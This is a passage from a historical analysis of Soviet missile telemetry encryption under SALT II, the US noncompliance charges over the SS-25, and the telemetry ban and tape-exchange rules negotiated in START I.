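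### How much the Soviet Union encrypted

The new missiles were the SS-N-20, a submarine missile with several warheads; the SS-24, an ICBM with ten; and the SS-25, a smaller, single-warhead ICBM that a truck could carry. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), John Pike and Jonathan Rich report encryption on all three. They also mention a suspicion that Soviet engineers were using capsules or narrow beams to withhold other data. Congressional sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the encrypted tests included a new version of the SS-18.

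Accounts of the timing differ. Reagan's secret *National Security Decision Directive (NSDD-121) on Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (January 1984) referred to a "high degree of encryption" since 1979. Pike and Rich date the heavy encryption from 1981, and the Washington Post reported a sharp increase around that year. Both dates could be right if the Soviet Union was already encrypting a good deal of telemetry in 1979 and later encrypted more. The SS-24 first flew in October 1982 and the SS-25 in February 1983, so the increase must have begun with other missiles.

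The US government kept its measurements of Soviet telemetry encryption secret, and the published figures vary widely. Pike and Rich cite reports of anything from 30 to 98 percent. A list of alleged Soviet violations that a member of Congress placed in the Congressional Record gives 95 to 100 percent. Reagan referred to "almost total encryption" of ballistic missile telemetry in a secret directive in early 1987, *National Security Decision Directive 260*. About three weeks later, he used nearly the same sentence in public, in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (Reagan, 1987), but replaced "almost total" with "extensive."

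None of the percentages comes with an explanation of how it was derived. They could refer to channels, tests or minutes of flight, and the figures of 30 and 98 may describe different missiles. The list in the Congressional Record is the least reliable source, because it also states as fact that the Soviet Union had secretly deployed 100 to 200 SS-16 missiles. The administration considered that charge only probable and the evidence for it ambiguous. The 1987 directive is the best evidence for the upper end of the range, although it gives no number. Reagan was addressing officials who had access to the intelligence, and he had less reason to exaggerate to them than to the public.

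Even a reliable percentage would not have settled whether the encryption was legal, because that depended on which channels were encrypted. But encrypting 98 percent of the channels would almost certainly have hidden measurements needed to verify the treaty.

Pike and Rich write that the United States had also encoded telemetry from shorter-range missiles and from a single-warhead ICBM. It had also used capsules to recover data on ICBM components during reentry, when extreme heat made radio transmission impossible. They give no dates, so it is unclear whether the ICBM tests contradict Carter's 1979 assurance to Brezhnev that the United States did not encrypt its test data. In any case, SALT II permitted such encryption if the hidden data had no bearing on the treaty's limits.

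### The American findings

On January 23, 1984, the White House sent Congress its first report on Soviet noncompliance. The report accused the Soviet Union of encrypting missile telemetry in violation of a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment afterward, and called the encryption "an example of deliberate impeding of verification" (White House, 1984). The charge covered two obligations because SALT II's status changed in 1981, when the Reagan administration made clear that it would not ratify the treaty. International law had obliged both signatories not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose until then, but afterward they were bound only by their political promises.

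The legal part of this charge was the weaker part. Defeating a treaty's object and purpose is more serious than breaking one of its rules, and according to the published accounts, the sharpest increase in encryption came after most of the period in question. The charge also needed evidence that the Soviets had denied telemetry deliberately, since SALT II prohibited only deliberate denial. In the secret directive nine days earlier, Reagan had concluded that Soviet encryption impeded verification, but had not called it deliberate. The public fact sheet did call it deliberate, but offered no evidence of intent. It also gave no figures on the amount of encryption and no example of a limit that analysts could no longer check.

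Gertz (1985), in *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts*, described a secret 1984 report in which officials wrote that the United States had no other normally available source of data for the SS-24, SS-25 or SS-N-20. Pike and Rich, by contrast, called telemetry a "secondary, redundant" source, because satellites, radars, ships and aircraft also watched Soviet tests. The two sides disagreed less than these statements suggest, since Pike and Rich accepted that telemetry was important for determining throw-weight and the weight of a reentry vehicle. They thought that cheating on such details would bring the Soviet Union little military advantage, so they were questioning how much the violation mattered rather than whether it had occurred.

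In a message to Congress on February 1, 1985, the White House (1985) reaffirmed the encryption charge. Five days later, in a secret directive, the White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), Reagan added that the encryption continued "despite U.S. requests for corrective action." The White House also changed the dates in its finding slightly, now charging that the Soviet Union had violated a legal obligation before 1981 and a political commitment "since 1982." Read literally, this leaves out 1981, when encryption reportedly rose. The gap probably reflects Reagan's decision in 1982 not to undercut SALT II as long as Moscow showed equal restraint.

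In December 1985 Reagan signed a directive titled *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*. Its numbered SALT II findings mention encryption only in connection with the SS-25, as "illustrative of the deliberate impeding of verification." The published version, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance*, has a separate entry on the encryption of ballistic missile telemetry. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires*, the only new charge in the report was that the Soviet Union had concealed which launchers went with which missiles during tests.

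Congress had required these reports, and some of its members wanted them to be severe. Before the second report, a critic of SALT named Sullivan told *Time*, for its article *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, that he and his patrons expected "a larger menu of SALT violations." Michael Krepon, a verification specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, complained in a newspaper story preserved by Papers Past that the December 1985 report failed to mention Soviet steps to dismantle old missile launchers. These remarks don't disprove the encryption finding, but they are reasons to look for the evidence behind it.

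### Should Washington have named the channels?

Soviet officials replied that their encryption did not impede verification and was therefore legal. They also offered to discuss it if Washington would name the channels it needed. The CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (September 1985), an interagency paper, confirms that the Soviets had asked for this information and that the United States had been "unwilling to provide those parameters."

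When American officials asked about an encrypted SS-25 test, a Soviet commissioner denied concealing data but added that the two sides had "no strict obligations" under an unratified treaty, according to Gertz. He was right about the law, but the United States was accusing Moscow of breaking a political promise in those years, one that Moscow claimed to be keeping.

According to Pike and Rich, the administration hesitated for months to raise encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission, reportedly because a complaint might lend legitimacy to a treaty it disliked, and did so only in 1983. By 1985 American officials were deeply divided over much of the Commission's agenda, but all the agencies agreed on what to say about encryption. The CIA director wanted to tell the Soviet side that the practice had to stop if existing agreements were to survive. He also wanted a "low-key" presentation,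 but the censored text omits his reasons.

The agreed American position was that the Soviet Union should stop the encryption that impeded verification and return to its transmission practices of June 1979, when the two sides signed SALT II. This avoided naming any channels, much as the National Reconnaissance Office later tried to do in START. But June 1979 was an awkward baseline because Carter had complained about Soviet encryption on the day of the signing, so a Soviet negotiator could reasonably have asked whether Washington now accepted the practices it had protested against.

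The Vienna summit gave American officials a better argument. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an executive branch account in which the Soviet side agreed that neither country could encrypt information on "parameters covered by the Treaty." That would clearly have barred encryption of throw-weight data. The American record of Carter's conversation with Brezhnev on June 18 contains no such statement, so Soviet officials may have made it in another meeting. A Senate staff report still concluded that the two sides had no agreed way of deciding when missing telemetry impeded verification.

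Accounts differ on why Washington refused to name the channels it needed. Officials told Pike and Rich that the Soviet Union already knew which ones they were. According to Gertz, the secret 1984 report warned that naming them would reveal the limits of American receivers. But if the Soviet Union already knew the channels, naming them could hardly have done much damage. Both explanations can be true only if Soviet engineers knew which measurements mattered but not which ones the United States could intercept and interpret.

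Pike and Rich thought Washington should name the channels. They argued that if the Soviet Union was already blocking them, identifying them would not compromise American intelligence any further and would put pressure on Moscow to reduce its encryption.

They were right that naming a channel could not deprive the United States of data it had already lost. But the Soviet Union was testing several missiles, and reported encryption levels as low as 30 percent suggest that some flights still had many open channels. If, for example, the SS-25 encoded propellant flow while an SS-18 still transmitted it in the clear, American officials who asked for propellant flow on the SS-25 would have told Soviet engineers that the open channel on the SS-18 was valuable too.

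Any list would also have encouraged the Soviet Union to encrypt everything not on it. If a new missile had made an unlisted measurement important, the United States would have had to ask for it.

In Gertz's article, Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence specialist at the Hoover Institution, raised another problem, that a state can mislead its rival if it knows which signals the rival depends on. Falsifying one channel would not have been easy, because analysts compare it with others, such as acceleration with chamber pressure. Soviet engineers would also have needed some way to recover the true readings. But knowing which channels the Americans trusted would have helped them plan such a deception.

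How much a list would have revealed to Moscow depended on what the United States put in it. The United States could have asked for acceleration, propellant flow and the other measurements that any missile engineer would use to calculate weight, without saying whether it had ever received them. It could even have named no channels and asked Moscow to leave unencrypted whatever an observer needed to calculate throw-weight. A request this general would have revealed very little. Moscow might have rejected it as too vague, but then the United States could have shown that the Soviet offer was not serious. Pike and Rich were wrong to think that identifying blocked channels carried no risk, but the administration could have tested the Soviet offer with much less risk to its intelligence than it claimed.

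For the longer term, Pike and Rich proposed a complete ban on encryption and other methods of denying telemetry, which would have removed the need to name any channels. They expected the military on both sides to dislike it, but the two governments adopted something close to it in START.

### The SS-25 and the SS-13

The encryption charge mattered most in the dispute over the SS-25. SALT II allowed each side one new type of ICBM, and Moscow had declared the SS-24 as its new type. On February 8, 1983, the Soviet Union began testing the SS-25 from Plesetsk, a range in northern Russia. When the United States asked about this second missile, the Soviet Union said it was a modernized SS-13.

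The SS-13 first flew in 1965. Problems with its guidance and motors held back the program, and the Soviet Union deployed only 60. Like the SS-25, it had three stages and burned solid propellant. The Soviet claim therefore depended on whether the two missiles' dimensions and weights were within 5 percent of each other.

The SS-13 was a convenient choice for Moscow. Pike and Rich write that the United States had never obtained complete data on its launch-weight or throw-weight, because the Soviet Union had tested it when American surveillance was less effective. They suspect that Soviet negotiators had planned to use the old missile as a loophole. During the SALT II talks, the Soviet delegation had suggested restricting only increases in a missile's dimensions, which would have allowed it to develop smaller missiles. The proposal shows that Moscow wanted room for a small missile, but not that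 it had already chosen the SS-13 as cover.

American analysts had to compare a poorly measured old missile with a new one whose telemetry was largely encrypted. American surveillance ships near the impact area were also reportedly out of action during at least one SS-25 test. In March 1983, after officials had reviewed the evidence, Reagan said it was difficult to have "hard and fast evidence" of a violation.

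The administration also argued that the SS-25 broke SALT II even if it was a version of the SS-13, as Moscow claimed. The treaty required an existing type's reentry vehicle to make up at least half of the missile's throw-weight, but the SS-25's reportedly made up 40 to 50 percent. If the missile was a new type, it violated the limit of one new type.

The January 1984 report based the second charge on only "the one test for which data are available." Soviet officials said the real reentry vehicle was heavy enough and implied that the test missile had carried a lighter instrument package. Pike and Rich thought four or five flights were too few to check this explanation. They also noted that SALT II had a more lenient weight rule for missiles that, like the SS-13, had no device for aiming the reentry vehicle. The SS-25 does have such a device, but the Soviet Union could still have tried to bring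 it under that rule and had not done so.

The rule was meant to prevent the addition of a second warhead, but Pike and Rich also doubted that the SS-25 had room for one. If its reentry vehicle took up 40 percent of the throw-weight, a second one of equal size would leave only 20 percent for the aiming device, guidance and everything else. Smaller warheads would have been easier to fit. Reagan wrote in the secret 1987 directive that the United States expected tests of a new version of the SS-25 that might have an option for several warheads, so the concern about spare capacity had some basis.

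The American finding on the new type became firmer. In January 1984 the administration called the SS-25 a "probable violation" on somewhat ambiguous evidence. In February 1985 it dropped the word "probable", citing "convincing evidence" from two years of testing. By June 1986 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was putting the SS-25's throw-weight at 50 percent more than the SS-13's, according to the Washington Post. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

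This progress complicated the encryption charge. The administration maintained that Soviet encoding had impeded verification, yet it also claimed to know that the SS-25 exceeded the treaty's limit by a wide margin. Both statements can be true if encryption delayed the judgment. A firm finding took two years of tests, and by the spring of 1985 the Soviet Union had told the Standing Consultative Commission that 18 SS-25 launchers were already deployed. A year later, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger counted 72 of the missiles. Under the administration's reading of SALT II, verification was valuable partly because it could reveal a prohibited missile before deployment, and the finding on the SS-25 came too late for that.

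### What the START figures show

Moscow later supplied the throw-weights it had refused to disclose. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* explains that the START data exchange, current as of September 1, 1990, included a throw-weight for each type of deployed ICBM and SLBM. The Soviet entries were 600 kilograms for the SS-13 and 1,000 kilograms for the newer SS-25. By these figures, the SS-25's throw-weight was about 67 percent greater, well above the 5 percent difference SALT II allowed and somewhat above the American estimate of 50 percent.

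The START figures are an imperfect test of a SALT II limit because the two treaties' rules may not give exactly the same weight for the same payload. SALT II compared the missiles' physical characteristics, while START gave each type an "accountable" throw-weight for treaty purposes. For later missiles, the *START Treaty Throw-Weight Protocol* required two test flights announced in advance to help the other side check the figure.

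However, the change in rules would have to account for a large difference. An SS-25 with a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms could qualify as a modernized SS-13 only if the older missile's throw-weight was at least 952 kilograms, not 600. Moscow also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the SS-25's throw-weight, since START limited the total throw-weight of each side's missiles. The American charge that the SS-25 was a second new type was almost certainly correct.

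The figures also help explain why the question stayed open for so long. If analysts in 1983 had overestimated the SS-13's throw-weight by 23 percent and underestimated the SS-25's by 23 percent, they would have calculated about 738 and 770 kilograms, a difference of less than 5 percent. Errors of that size were hard to rule out because the data on the SS-13 were old and the SS-25's telemetry was encrypted. Better measurements of either missile would have revealed the actual difference, and continued observation of the SS-25 evidently provided them.

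The 50 percent charge remains unproven because the throw-weight figures do not give the weight of the reentry vehicle. They show only that an SS-25 reentry vehicle needed to weigh at least 500 kilograms. Both American charges depended on the SS-25's throw-weight, so both would have been weaker if analysts had overestimated it, as Akhromeyev claimed. For example, a reentry vehicle of 450 kilograms is 45 percent of 1,000 kilograms but 71 percent of 630, the most that a modernized SS-13 could have carried. By obscuring throw-weight, the Soviet Union therefore made both charges harder to prove.

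### Why the Soviet Union encrypted so much

The Soviet Union may plausibly have encrypted the SS-25's telemetry to hide a violation. Moscow claimed that the missile was within 5 percent of the SS-13, and readable telemetry would have helped to disprove this. Officials told the Washington Post that encryption was heaviest on this missile. But Pike and Rich observed that the encryption had led the United States to examine the SS-25 more closely, so it was a poor way to avoid suspicion.

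The motive fits the other two missiles less well. Moscow had declared the SS-24 as its one new type, although SALT II still limited its size, its warheads and how much it could vary during testing. The 5 percent rule did not apply to submarine missiles such as the SS-N-20, but SALT II did cap their weight. Both 1985 directives refer to a separate, secret finding on an unnamed submarine missile, and the first identifies the subject as throw-weight. American officials may therefore have suspected that this missile also violated the treaty, but the public record does not identify the missile or the evidence.

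Pike and Rich suggested that the Soviet Union wanted to protect data on accuracy. The United States was looking for ways to make its land-based missiles less vulnerable, and knowing how accurate Soviet warheads were would have helped. This explains why Soviet engineers would encode guidance channels on all three missiles, but not why they would encode nearly everything. Pike and Rich write that the two SS-18 tests of 1978 were the first in which the Soviet Union encrypted information useful for calculating throw-weight, so the encryption already covered more than accuracy data before SALT II was signed.

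Ralph Earle, who headed the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, gave the Washington Post another explanation. In his "subjective view," the Soviet Union increased its encryption when the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty but would merely avoid undercutting it. Moscow would then have had less to gain from leaving its telemetry unencrypted. The reported increase around 1981 and the Soviet commissioner's remark about having "no strict obligations" both support this explanation. Pike and Rich similarly thought that Reagan's lack of enthusiasm for SALT II had weakened Moscow's incentive to cooperate.

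Earle had helped negotiate the encryption rule, so he had reason to blame the failure to ratify it rather than its wording. The Soviet Union was also introducing new missiles at about the same time, and it might well have encrypted those more heavily than old ones whatever happened to the treaty. If Reagan's directive is right that encryption had been high since 1979, the change in American policy cannot explain how the practice began.

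The failure to ratify SALT II may explain why the Soviet Union encrypted more telemetry. Soviet military officials had always had reasons to encrypt as much as they could, but political leaders had a reason to restrain them while ratification seemed possible. Once that prospect disappeared, Moscow had less to lose from secrecy. The SS-25 then gave it a specific reason to conceal throw-weight. This explanation fits the timing of the encryption and the variety of missiles involved better than a plan to hide violations on all of them, but without Soviet records on the encryption decisions it remains an inference.

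### Reagan's decision in 1986

In June 1985 Reagan agreed to keep observing SALT II for the time being, but called on the Soviet Union to correct its violations. The United States then retired a Poseidon missile submarine to stay within the treaty's limits when a new Trident submarine entered service. Critics thought this was a mistake. *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* (Holmes, 1985) cited the SS-25 and encrypted telemetry and argued that unconditional American compliance gave Moscow no incentive to change its behavior.

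On May 27, 1986, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its strategic forces on SALT limits. The Washington Post reported that he had named two Soviet programs as violations of SALT II, the SS-25 and telemetry encryption. He later called Soviet noncompliance the "primary reason" for the decision, and also cited the Soviet military buildup and the lack of progress in arms negotiations.

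Encryption alone probably did not cause the decision. Reagan had called it a violation in January 1984 but kept observing the treaty for more than two years. By then the Soviet Union had deployed the SS-25, and SALT II had passed the date it would have expired. Compliance was also becoming harder for the United States. Holmes estimated that it would have to dismantle between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads on multiple-warhead missiles by 1991 to stay within the limits. The United States was also developing a small ICBM, the Midgetman, alongside the larger MX, and the rule that the SS-25 had broken would eventually have prevented it from testing both.

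The encryption charge nevertheless gave Reagan an argument for stronger verification that the other violations did not, and he used it repeatedly. He could accept some extra launchers or a prohibited missile and respond by building more weapons, but concealed test data cast doubt on whether the United States could check any future agreement on missile characteristics.

The United States stayed within SALT II's numerical limits until November 28, 1986, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped for cruise missiles. By exceeding them, it also gave up the only agreement that restricted encryption on Soviet long-range missiles. A few months later, Reagan wrote in the secret directive that Soviet encryption was still obstructing American monitoring.

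## START I: open telemetry and exchanged tapes, 1985 to 2009

SALT II banned telemetry encryption only when it impeded verification, so the United States had to argue that a particular use did so. START I replaced this rule with a nearly complete ban on hiding telemetry, which made almost any encryption a violation, whatever data the encrypted channels carried. After each flight, the testing state also had to give the other side a recording of the telemetry and some of the information needed to interpret it.

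### From a conditional rule to a ban

The United States had wanted a complete ban since 1977, and the dispute over the SS-25 gave it another reason. Soviet motives are harder to document. Yuri Nazarkin, who headed the Soviet delegation from April 1989, writes in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* that the two sides agreed at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 that verification should be "effective and give full assurance," but apparently discussed no specific measures. Military and technical experts worked those out later in Geneva.

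The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 probably made open telemetry easier for Moscow to accept. The Congressional Research Service describes it as the first agreement with extensive cooperative measures on Soviet and American territory, including inspections of missile facilities. After accepting these measures, Soviet negotiators could hardly repeat the argument Brezhnev had made in Vienna, that the two sides had agreed to rely on national technical means.

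Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, still faced opposition at home. Nazarkin writes that Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee's secretary for defense, tried several times to stop the START talks. The "Big Five," a group of institutions that included the military, the arms industries and the KGB, also had to approve the delegation's instructions. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* describes the group's meetings as often heated. Several members of the group were responsible for the secrets that open telemetry would reveal, which may help explain why Moscow settled the issue only in the last weeks.

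By February 1990 the two governments were negotiating what American officials called a Data Denial Agreement. During talks in Moscow that month, Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, wrote "Church of the Immaculate Reception Our Lady of Telemetry" on the Soviet foreign ministry's stationery, next to a printed drawing of its building, according to the State Department's *Chapter 4, February–April 1990*, a list of documents from the period.

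American officials also wanted exceptions. The National Reconnaissance Office's *Data Denial Agreement Implications* (1990) outlines the terms as the office then understood them. Each side could encrypt telemetry from some boosters used for research. It could also encrypt telemetry from the stages of retired missile types when they were used for satellite launches or any other purpose except missile tests. Some officials feared that the Soviet Union would test improvements in secret by putting upper stages from a missile still in service on top of an exempt first stage. They suggested applying the encryption ban to every ballistic missile stage at all times.

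The office had a particular reason to object, because the ban on encryption might lead the negotiators to count upper stages as "treaty-limited items" for suspect-site inspections. The American position in START was that only first stages counted. If upper stages counted too, Soviet inspectors might be able to demand access to much smaller spaces, including some that held satellites. In a second memorandum, *Data Denial Agreement* (1990), the National Reconnaissance Office added that it needed rocket motors like the Minuteman III's third stage to lift satellites into higher orbits. It asked the negotiators to exempt a payload's telemetry at least after the payload separated from the last booster stage.

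### Signal strength

Even unencrypted telemetry is useless if the signal is too weak to receive. In the fall of 1990, American officials debated a proposed rule that missiles transmit with at least one watt of power. The National Reconnaissance Office opposed the rule in its *DNRO-DCI Memo Re* (1990) and preferred the "current practices" standard, which it also recommended that November.

A minimum power level can make matters worse if existing transmitters exceed it. If engineers cut a missile's transmitter from ten watts to one, every receiver collects a tenth of the signal. To make up the loss, a listener needs an antenna with ten times the area or a position about a third as far away. A satellite in a high orbit cannot move closer, so the United States would have to build one with a larger antenna. The office's director, Martin Faga, therefore warned of "future cost growth" as well as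 lost data.

Faga also asked for an exchange of telemetry data to guard against later changes in collection conditions. The intelligence agencies did not all agree on how to protect the signal. According to a cover note to the November 1990 NRO memorandum, Admiral Studemann, the NSA's director, wanted to negotiate detailed technical parameters at the start. The memorandum itself describes the data available under existing Soviet practices as "adequate but not robust," either over a whole test or from one launch to the next. The United States was therefore still receiving usable telemetry in 1990, and exchanged tapes would fill the gaps.

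### The American draft of December 1990

On December 6, 1990, senior officials in Washington agreed on a new approach, which Scowcroft circulated to the agencies in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Over the following days, American negotiators gave the Soviets a version of it during ministerial talks in Washington and Houston. The text appears in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1990).

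Under this draft, the two sides would exchange tapes after every flight, along with the information needed to convert the recorded numbers into physical units and a record of the missile's acceleration. For five years, each side would keep transmitting as it had on December 1, 1990, while the two worked out permanent rules for the signal. If they could not agree, either could adopt the other's practices. The United States was prepared to accept three years instead of five.

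The draft also protected American secrets. The information each side would have to supply for reading the tapes excluded measurements made inside a reentry vehicle. A state could also withhold information about an anomaly in a test if disclosure would create "significant national security concerns." The purpose, according to the paper attached to Scowcroft's memorandum, was to avoid revealing serious and unexpected problems and whether the repairs had worked. A state could use this exemption on only a few flights a year and would have to explain why. It could never withhold information the other side needed to follow acceleration, stage separation and the release of reentry vehicles.

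American officials were now arguing, much as Soviet negotiators had in SALT II, that a state should be able to keep data private if no treaty limit depended on it. But their draft listed the information that had to stay available, whereas SALT II had left that decision to the testing state.

If a state could withhold the key to all "reentry vehicle data," it might send measurements of the booster through a transmitter in the reentry vehicle and claim the same protection. Scowcroft asked the agencies to study two remedies. One was to allow withholding only after the reentry vehicle had separated from the missile. The other was to limit how much telemetry a state could label as reentry vehicle data before separation.

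### The last month of negotiations

The two governments had planned to sign START in February 1991, but telemetry was still unsettled in July. In his U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history, Edward Rowny calls the Soviet refusal to exchange telemetry data one of the major obstacles that summer. He thought it was misleading of President Bush to call the remaining problems merely technical.

On July 8 Nazarkin had lunch in Geneva with his American counterpart, Linton Brooks. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991), Brooks asked whether Moscow would put parts of the ban into effect early. Nazarkin, who seemed upset that his government had left him out of the coming ministerial meeting, did not answer and said only that the effort in Moscow was focused on tape exchange.

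That remark and Rowny's recollection suggest that Moscow found it harder to hand over tapes than to stop encrypting. A ban on encryption would help the United States only when its receivers could pick up the signal. A tape could cover the whole flight, including the first minute after liftoff, which American ground stations had rarely been able to record.

In his later account of the negotiations, Nazarkin mentions telemetry only once, in a list of verification measures, and says all major issues had been solved by June 1991. The documents from that summer give telemetry more importance and are better evidence on this point. Nazarkin had been dealing with many subjects, while a separate group handled the technical work on verification.

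He does explain how the final meeting came about. At the American ambassador's Fourth of July reception in Geneva, he and Brooks reviewed the open issues and concluded that only the chiefs of the two general staffs could settle them. Colin Powell and Mikhail Moiseyev met in Washington a few days later, alongside the foreign ministers. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that on July 11 Secretary of State James Baker called new Soviet offers on telemetry encryption and new types of missile "meaningful and substantial."

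The dispute over new types had also changed since SALT II. In December 1990 the Soviet side proposed the old definition, with its 5 percent limits. The United States refused to include throw-weight because it would cause "ambiguities and compliance concerns similar to those in SALT II." Washington had apparently concluded from the SS-25 that a rule should not depend on such a small change in a quantity so hard to measure. Rowny, however, recalls that by mid-1991 the Soviets were the ones refusing to take throw-weight into account.

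According to Nazarkin, the Soviet Union was developing a new mobile ICBM, and the Americans wanted to set the size and throw-weight thresholds high enough to make it count as an existing type. The two sides may therefore have changed their positions as they worked out how each version of the definition would affect that missile.

The Washington meeting left little time for drafting. A July 18 cable, published by the State Department, says that the delegation had wanted at least four weeks before the signing and had been given two. The Soviet delegation in Geneva had no new instructions and knew only what the Americans had told it about the Washington agreements. The cable reports that the treaty's article and protocol on telemetry had "now been drafted" and that the Soviets should accept them, adding "cross your fingers." The Americans had probably written most of the text. The delegation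 expected to leave unfinished details to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which START created to handle questions about carrying out the treaty.

### Broadcasting everything

Article X of START required the testing state to make measurements on board during each ICBM or SLBM flight test and to broadcast all the telemetry they produced. It prohibited any activity that denied full access to the telemetry. The Congressional Research Service lists the methods it named:

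- encryption;
- jamming, which means drowning out the signal with another one;
- broadcasting in a narrow beam;
- encapsulation, including the use of ejectable capsules and recoverable reentry vehicles.

This list settled the old argument over whether a "tape bucket" counted as denial. It also removed two of the conditions in the SALT II rule, so the United States no longer had to prove that denial was deliberate or that it impeded verification.

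The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the official American commentary as copied by the Federation of American Scientists, says that Article X did not oblige the testing state to make any specific measurement. Engineers could therefore still leave a sensor off the missile, as under SALT II, but their own side would also lose the data. They still had to supply a record of acceleration, calculated from engineering estimates if they had made no relevant measurements.

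START also required notice before each launch. According to a 2009 summary in Russian Life, the notice had to specify the telemetry's broadcast frequencies, its types of modulation, and whether the flight would use encapsulation or encryption. Earlier, American analysts had to work out most of this by searching for the signal.

### Tapes, summaries and deadlines

The treaty's parties amended its Telemetry Protocol several times. Under the amended text available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, the testing state had to hand over tapes of everything the missile broadcast and any tapes of encapsulated data that it recovered. The state could supply copies and merge recordings from several ground stations, as long as it left nothing out.

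Each tape had to come with a summary that identified the missile, the date, the recorder and the recording speed, and described what was on each track. The summary also listed any gaps or poor stretches in the recording, with their times and, where possible, the reasons for them. The receiving side could then tell declared gaps from undeclared ones.

| Obligation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First demonstration of tapes and playback equipment, with sample data | 120 days after signature |
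| Demonstration of different tapes or equipment | 30 days before their first use on a flight |
| Description of a new recording format that needs no new equipment | 60 days before the flight |
| Tapes, summaries, interpretive data and acceleration profile | 50 days after the flight, later extended to 65 |
| Complaint about an incomplete or unreadable tape | 45 days after receiving it |
| Explanation or new copies | 30 days after the complaint |

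Under the longer deadline, a state could wait up to 140 days after a flight to receive a good copy or learn that none existed. This was slow for military intelligence but fast enough for verifying a treaty, since a missile usually needs a long series of tests before deployment. In the meantime, the state had its own recording of the broadcast if its stations had picked it up.

### Why the tapes needed a key

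A tape of modern digital telemetry holds a long string of ones and zeros. Telemetry equipment groups these bits into words and the words into frames, and marks the start or end of each frame with a distinctive pattern. Anyone who does not know the word length will divide the string in the wrong places. Two measurements may alternate in the same position in the frame. The equipment may also compress the data before transmission, and compressed data can look much like encrypted data to someone who does not know the compression method.

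The Protocol therefore required two kinds of interpretive data. The first described the format of all telemetry except data that both originated in a reentry vehicle and was broadcast from it. Because the exception required both conditions, a state could not withhold the format of booster measurements by sending them through a reentry vehicle's transmitter. The format description included word and frame lengths, the position of every data element, how bits represented negative numbers, and any method of compression or error correction.

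The second kind of interpretive data covered fewer measurements but gave their meaning. The testing state had to name certain measurements and supply the factors for converting them into physical units. It owed this only for data needed to determine three things:

- the acceleration of the stages and of the mechanism that dispenses the reentry vehicles;
- the times at which the stages and the dispensing mechanism separated;
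- the times of the commands to separate reentry vehicles and of their actual release.

An example with invented numbers shows why the conversion factors mattered. Suppose a channel's reading rises from 250 to 700 during a stage's burn, and the correct conversion is to multiply by 0.1 and subtract 10. The acceleration then rises from 15 to 60 meters per second squared, a factor of 4, and the missile has burned 75 percent of its mass. An analyst with a perfect copy of the tape but no conversion factors might have assumed that the readings were proportional to acceleration. That would have given a factor of 2.8 and a burned mass of about 64 percent, and the tape would not have revealed the mistake.

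The December 1990 draft would have required states to give enough information to convert all telemetry outside the reentry vehicle into physical units. Under the final Protocol, a state had to give the location of its engine pressure readings but could label them arbitrarily and withhold the scale, which reduced the excess disclosure, at least on paper. The negotiators also dropped the draft's exemption for anomalies, so a state could not remove the record of an embarrassing failure from the tape.

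The Protocol also required an acceleration profile, a finished calculation of the missile's acceleration in three dimensions at least five times per second, with a precision better than 0.1 meters per second squared where possible. For a flight with 255 seconds of powered ascent, as in Brandwein's example, that meant at least 1,275 sets of figures, plus more for the dispensing mechanism. The testing state had to use all its relevant measurements, including those from its own radars and other ground instruments.

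Analysts could check each record against the others. They could calculate acceleration from the tape and compare it with the profile, then compare the tape with the signal that American or Soviet receivers had recorded during the flight. A state falsifying the profile would also have had to falsify the tape and the live broadcast in the same way.

### The limits that needed the data

START limited the total throw-weight of each side's deployed missiles, starting seven years after the treaty entered into force, according to the treaty text reproduced by Equipo Nizkor. In December 1990 the United States proposed setting this limit at 54 percent of the Soviet total at signature. Telemetry helped each side check the throw-weight the other had declared for a missile.

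With the promised precision, an acceleration profile gives accurate weight ratios. If acceleration rises from 15 to 60 meters per second squared and each figure may be off by 0.1, the fourfold fall in mass is accurate to within about 1 percent. Analysts still needed at least one weight in kilograms to set the scale, as they had in the 1960s. But START also provided for exhibitions where inspectors could confirm a missile's technical characteristics, so analysts did not have to rely on satellite photographs for its dimensions.

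Telemetry also helped determine how many warheads to attribute to a missile. START assigned each missile type a number of warheads, and every deployed missile of that type counted as carrying that many, whatever its actual load. For future types, the United States proposed using the largest number of reentry vehicles that the missile had released in tests, including simulated releases. The number could not be lower than 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest reentry vehicle, rounded down. Like SALT II's half-weight rule, this minimum guarded against adding warheads later.

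For a missile with a throw-weight of 3,500 kilograms and a lightest reentry vehicle of 200 kilograms, the minimum is 7 warheads (0.4 × 3,500 ÷ 200). If analysts knew only that the throw-weight was between 3,000 and 4,000 kilograms, as in the earlier example of an encrypted flow channel, they would calculate a minimum of 6, 7 or 8. For 100 such missiles, that range amounts to 200 warheads, or about 3 percent of the treaty's limit of 6,000.

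An acceleration profile can also show the dispensing mechanism maneuvering, but it may barely show a release. Suppose the mechanism and its load weigh 2,000 kilograms and accelerate at 1 meter per second squared. Releasing a 200-kilogram reentry vehicle raises the acceleration by about 0.11 meters per second squared, only slightly more than the permitted error. The separate data on release commands and release times were therefore useful even to an analyst with a good profile.

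### The permitted exceptions

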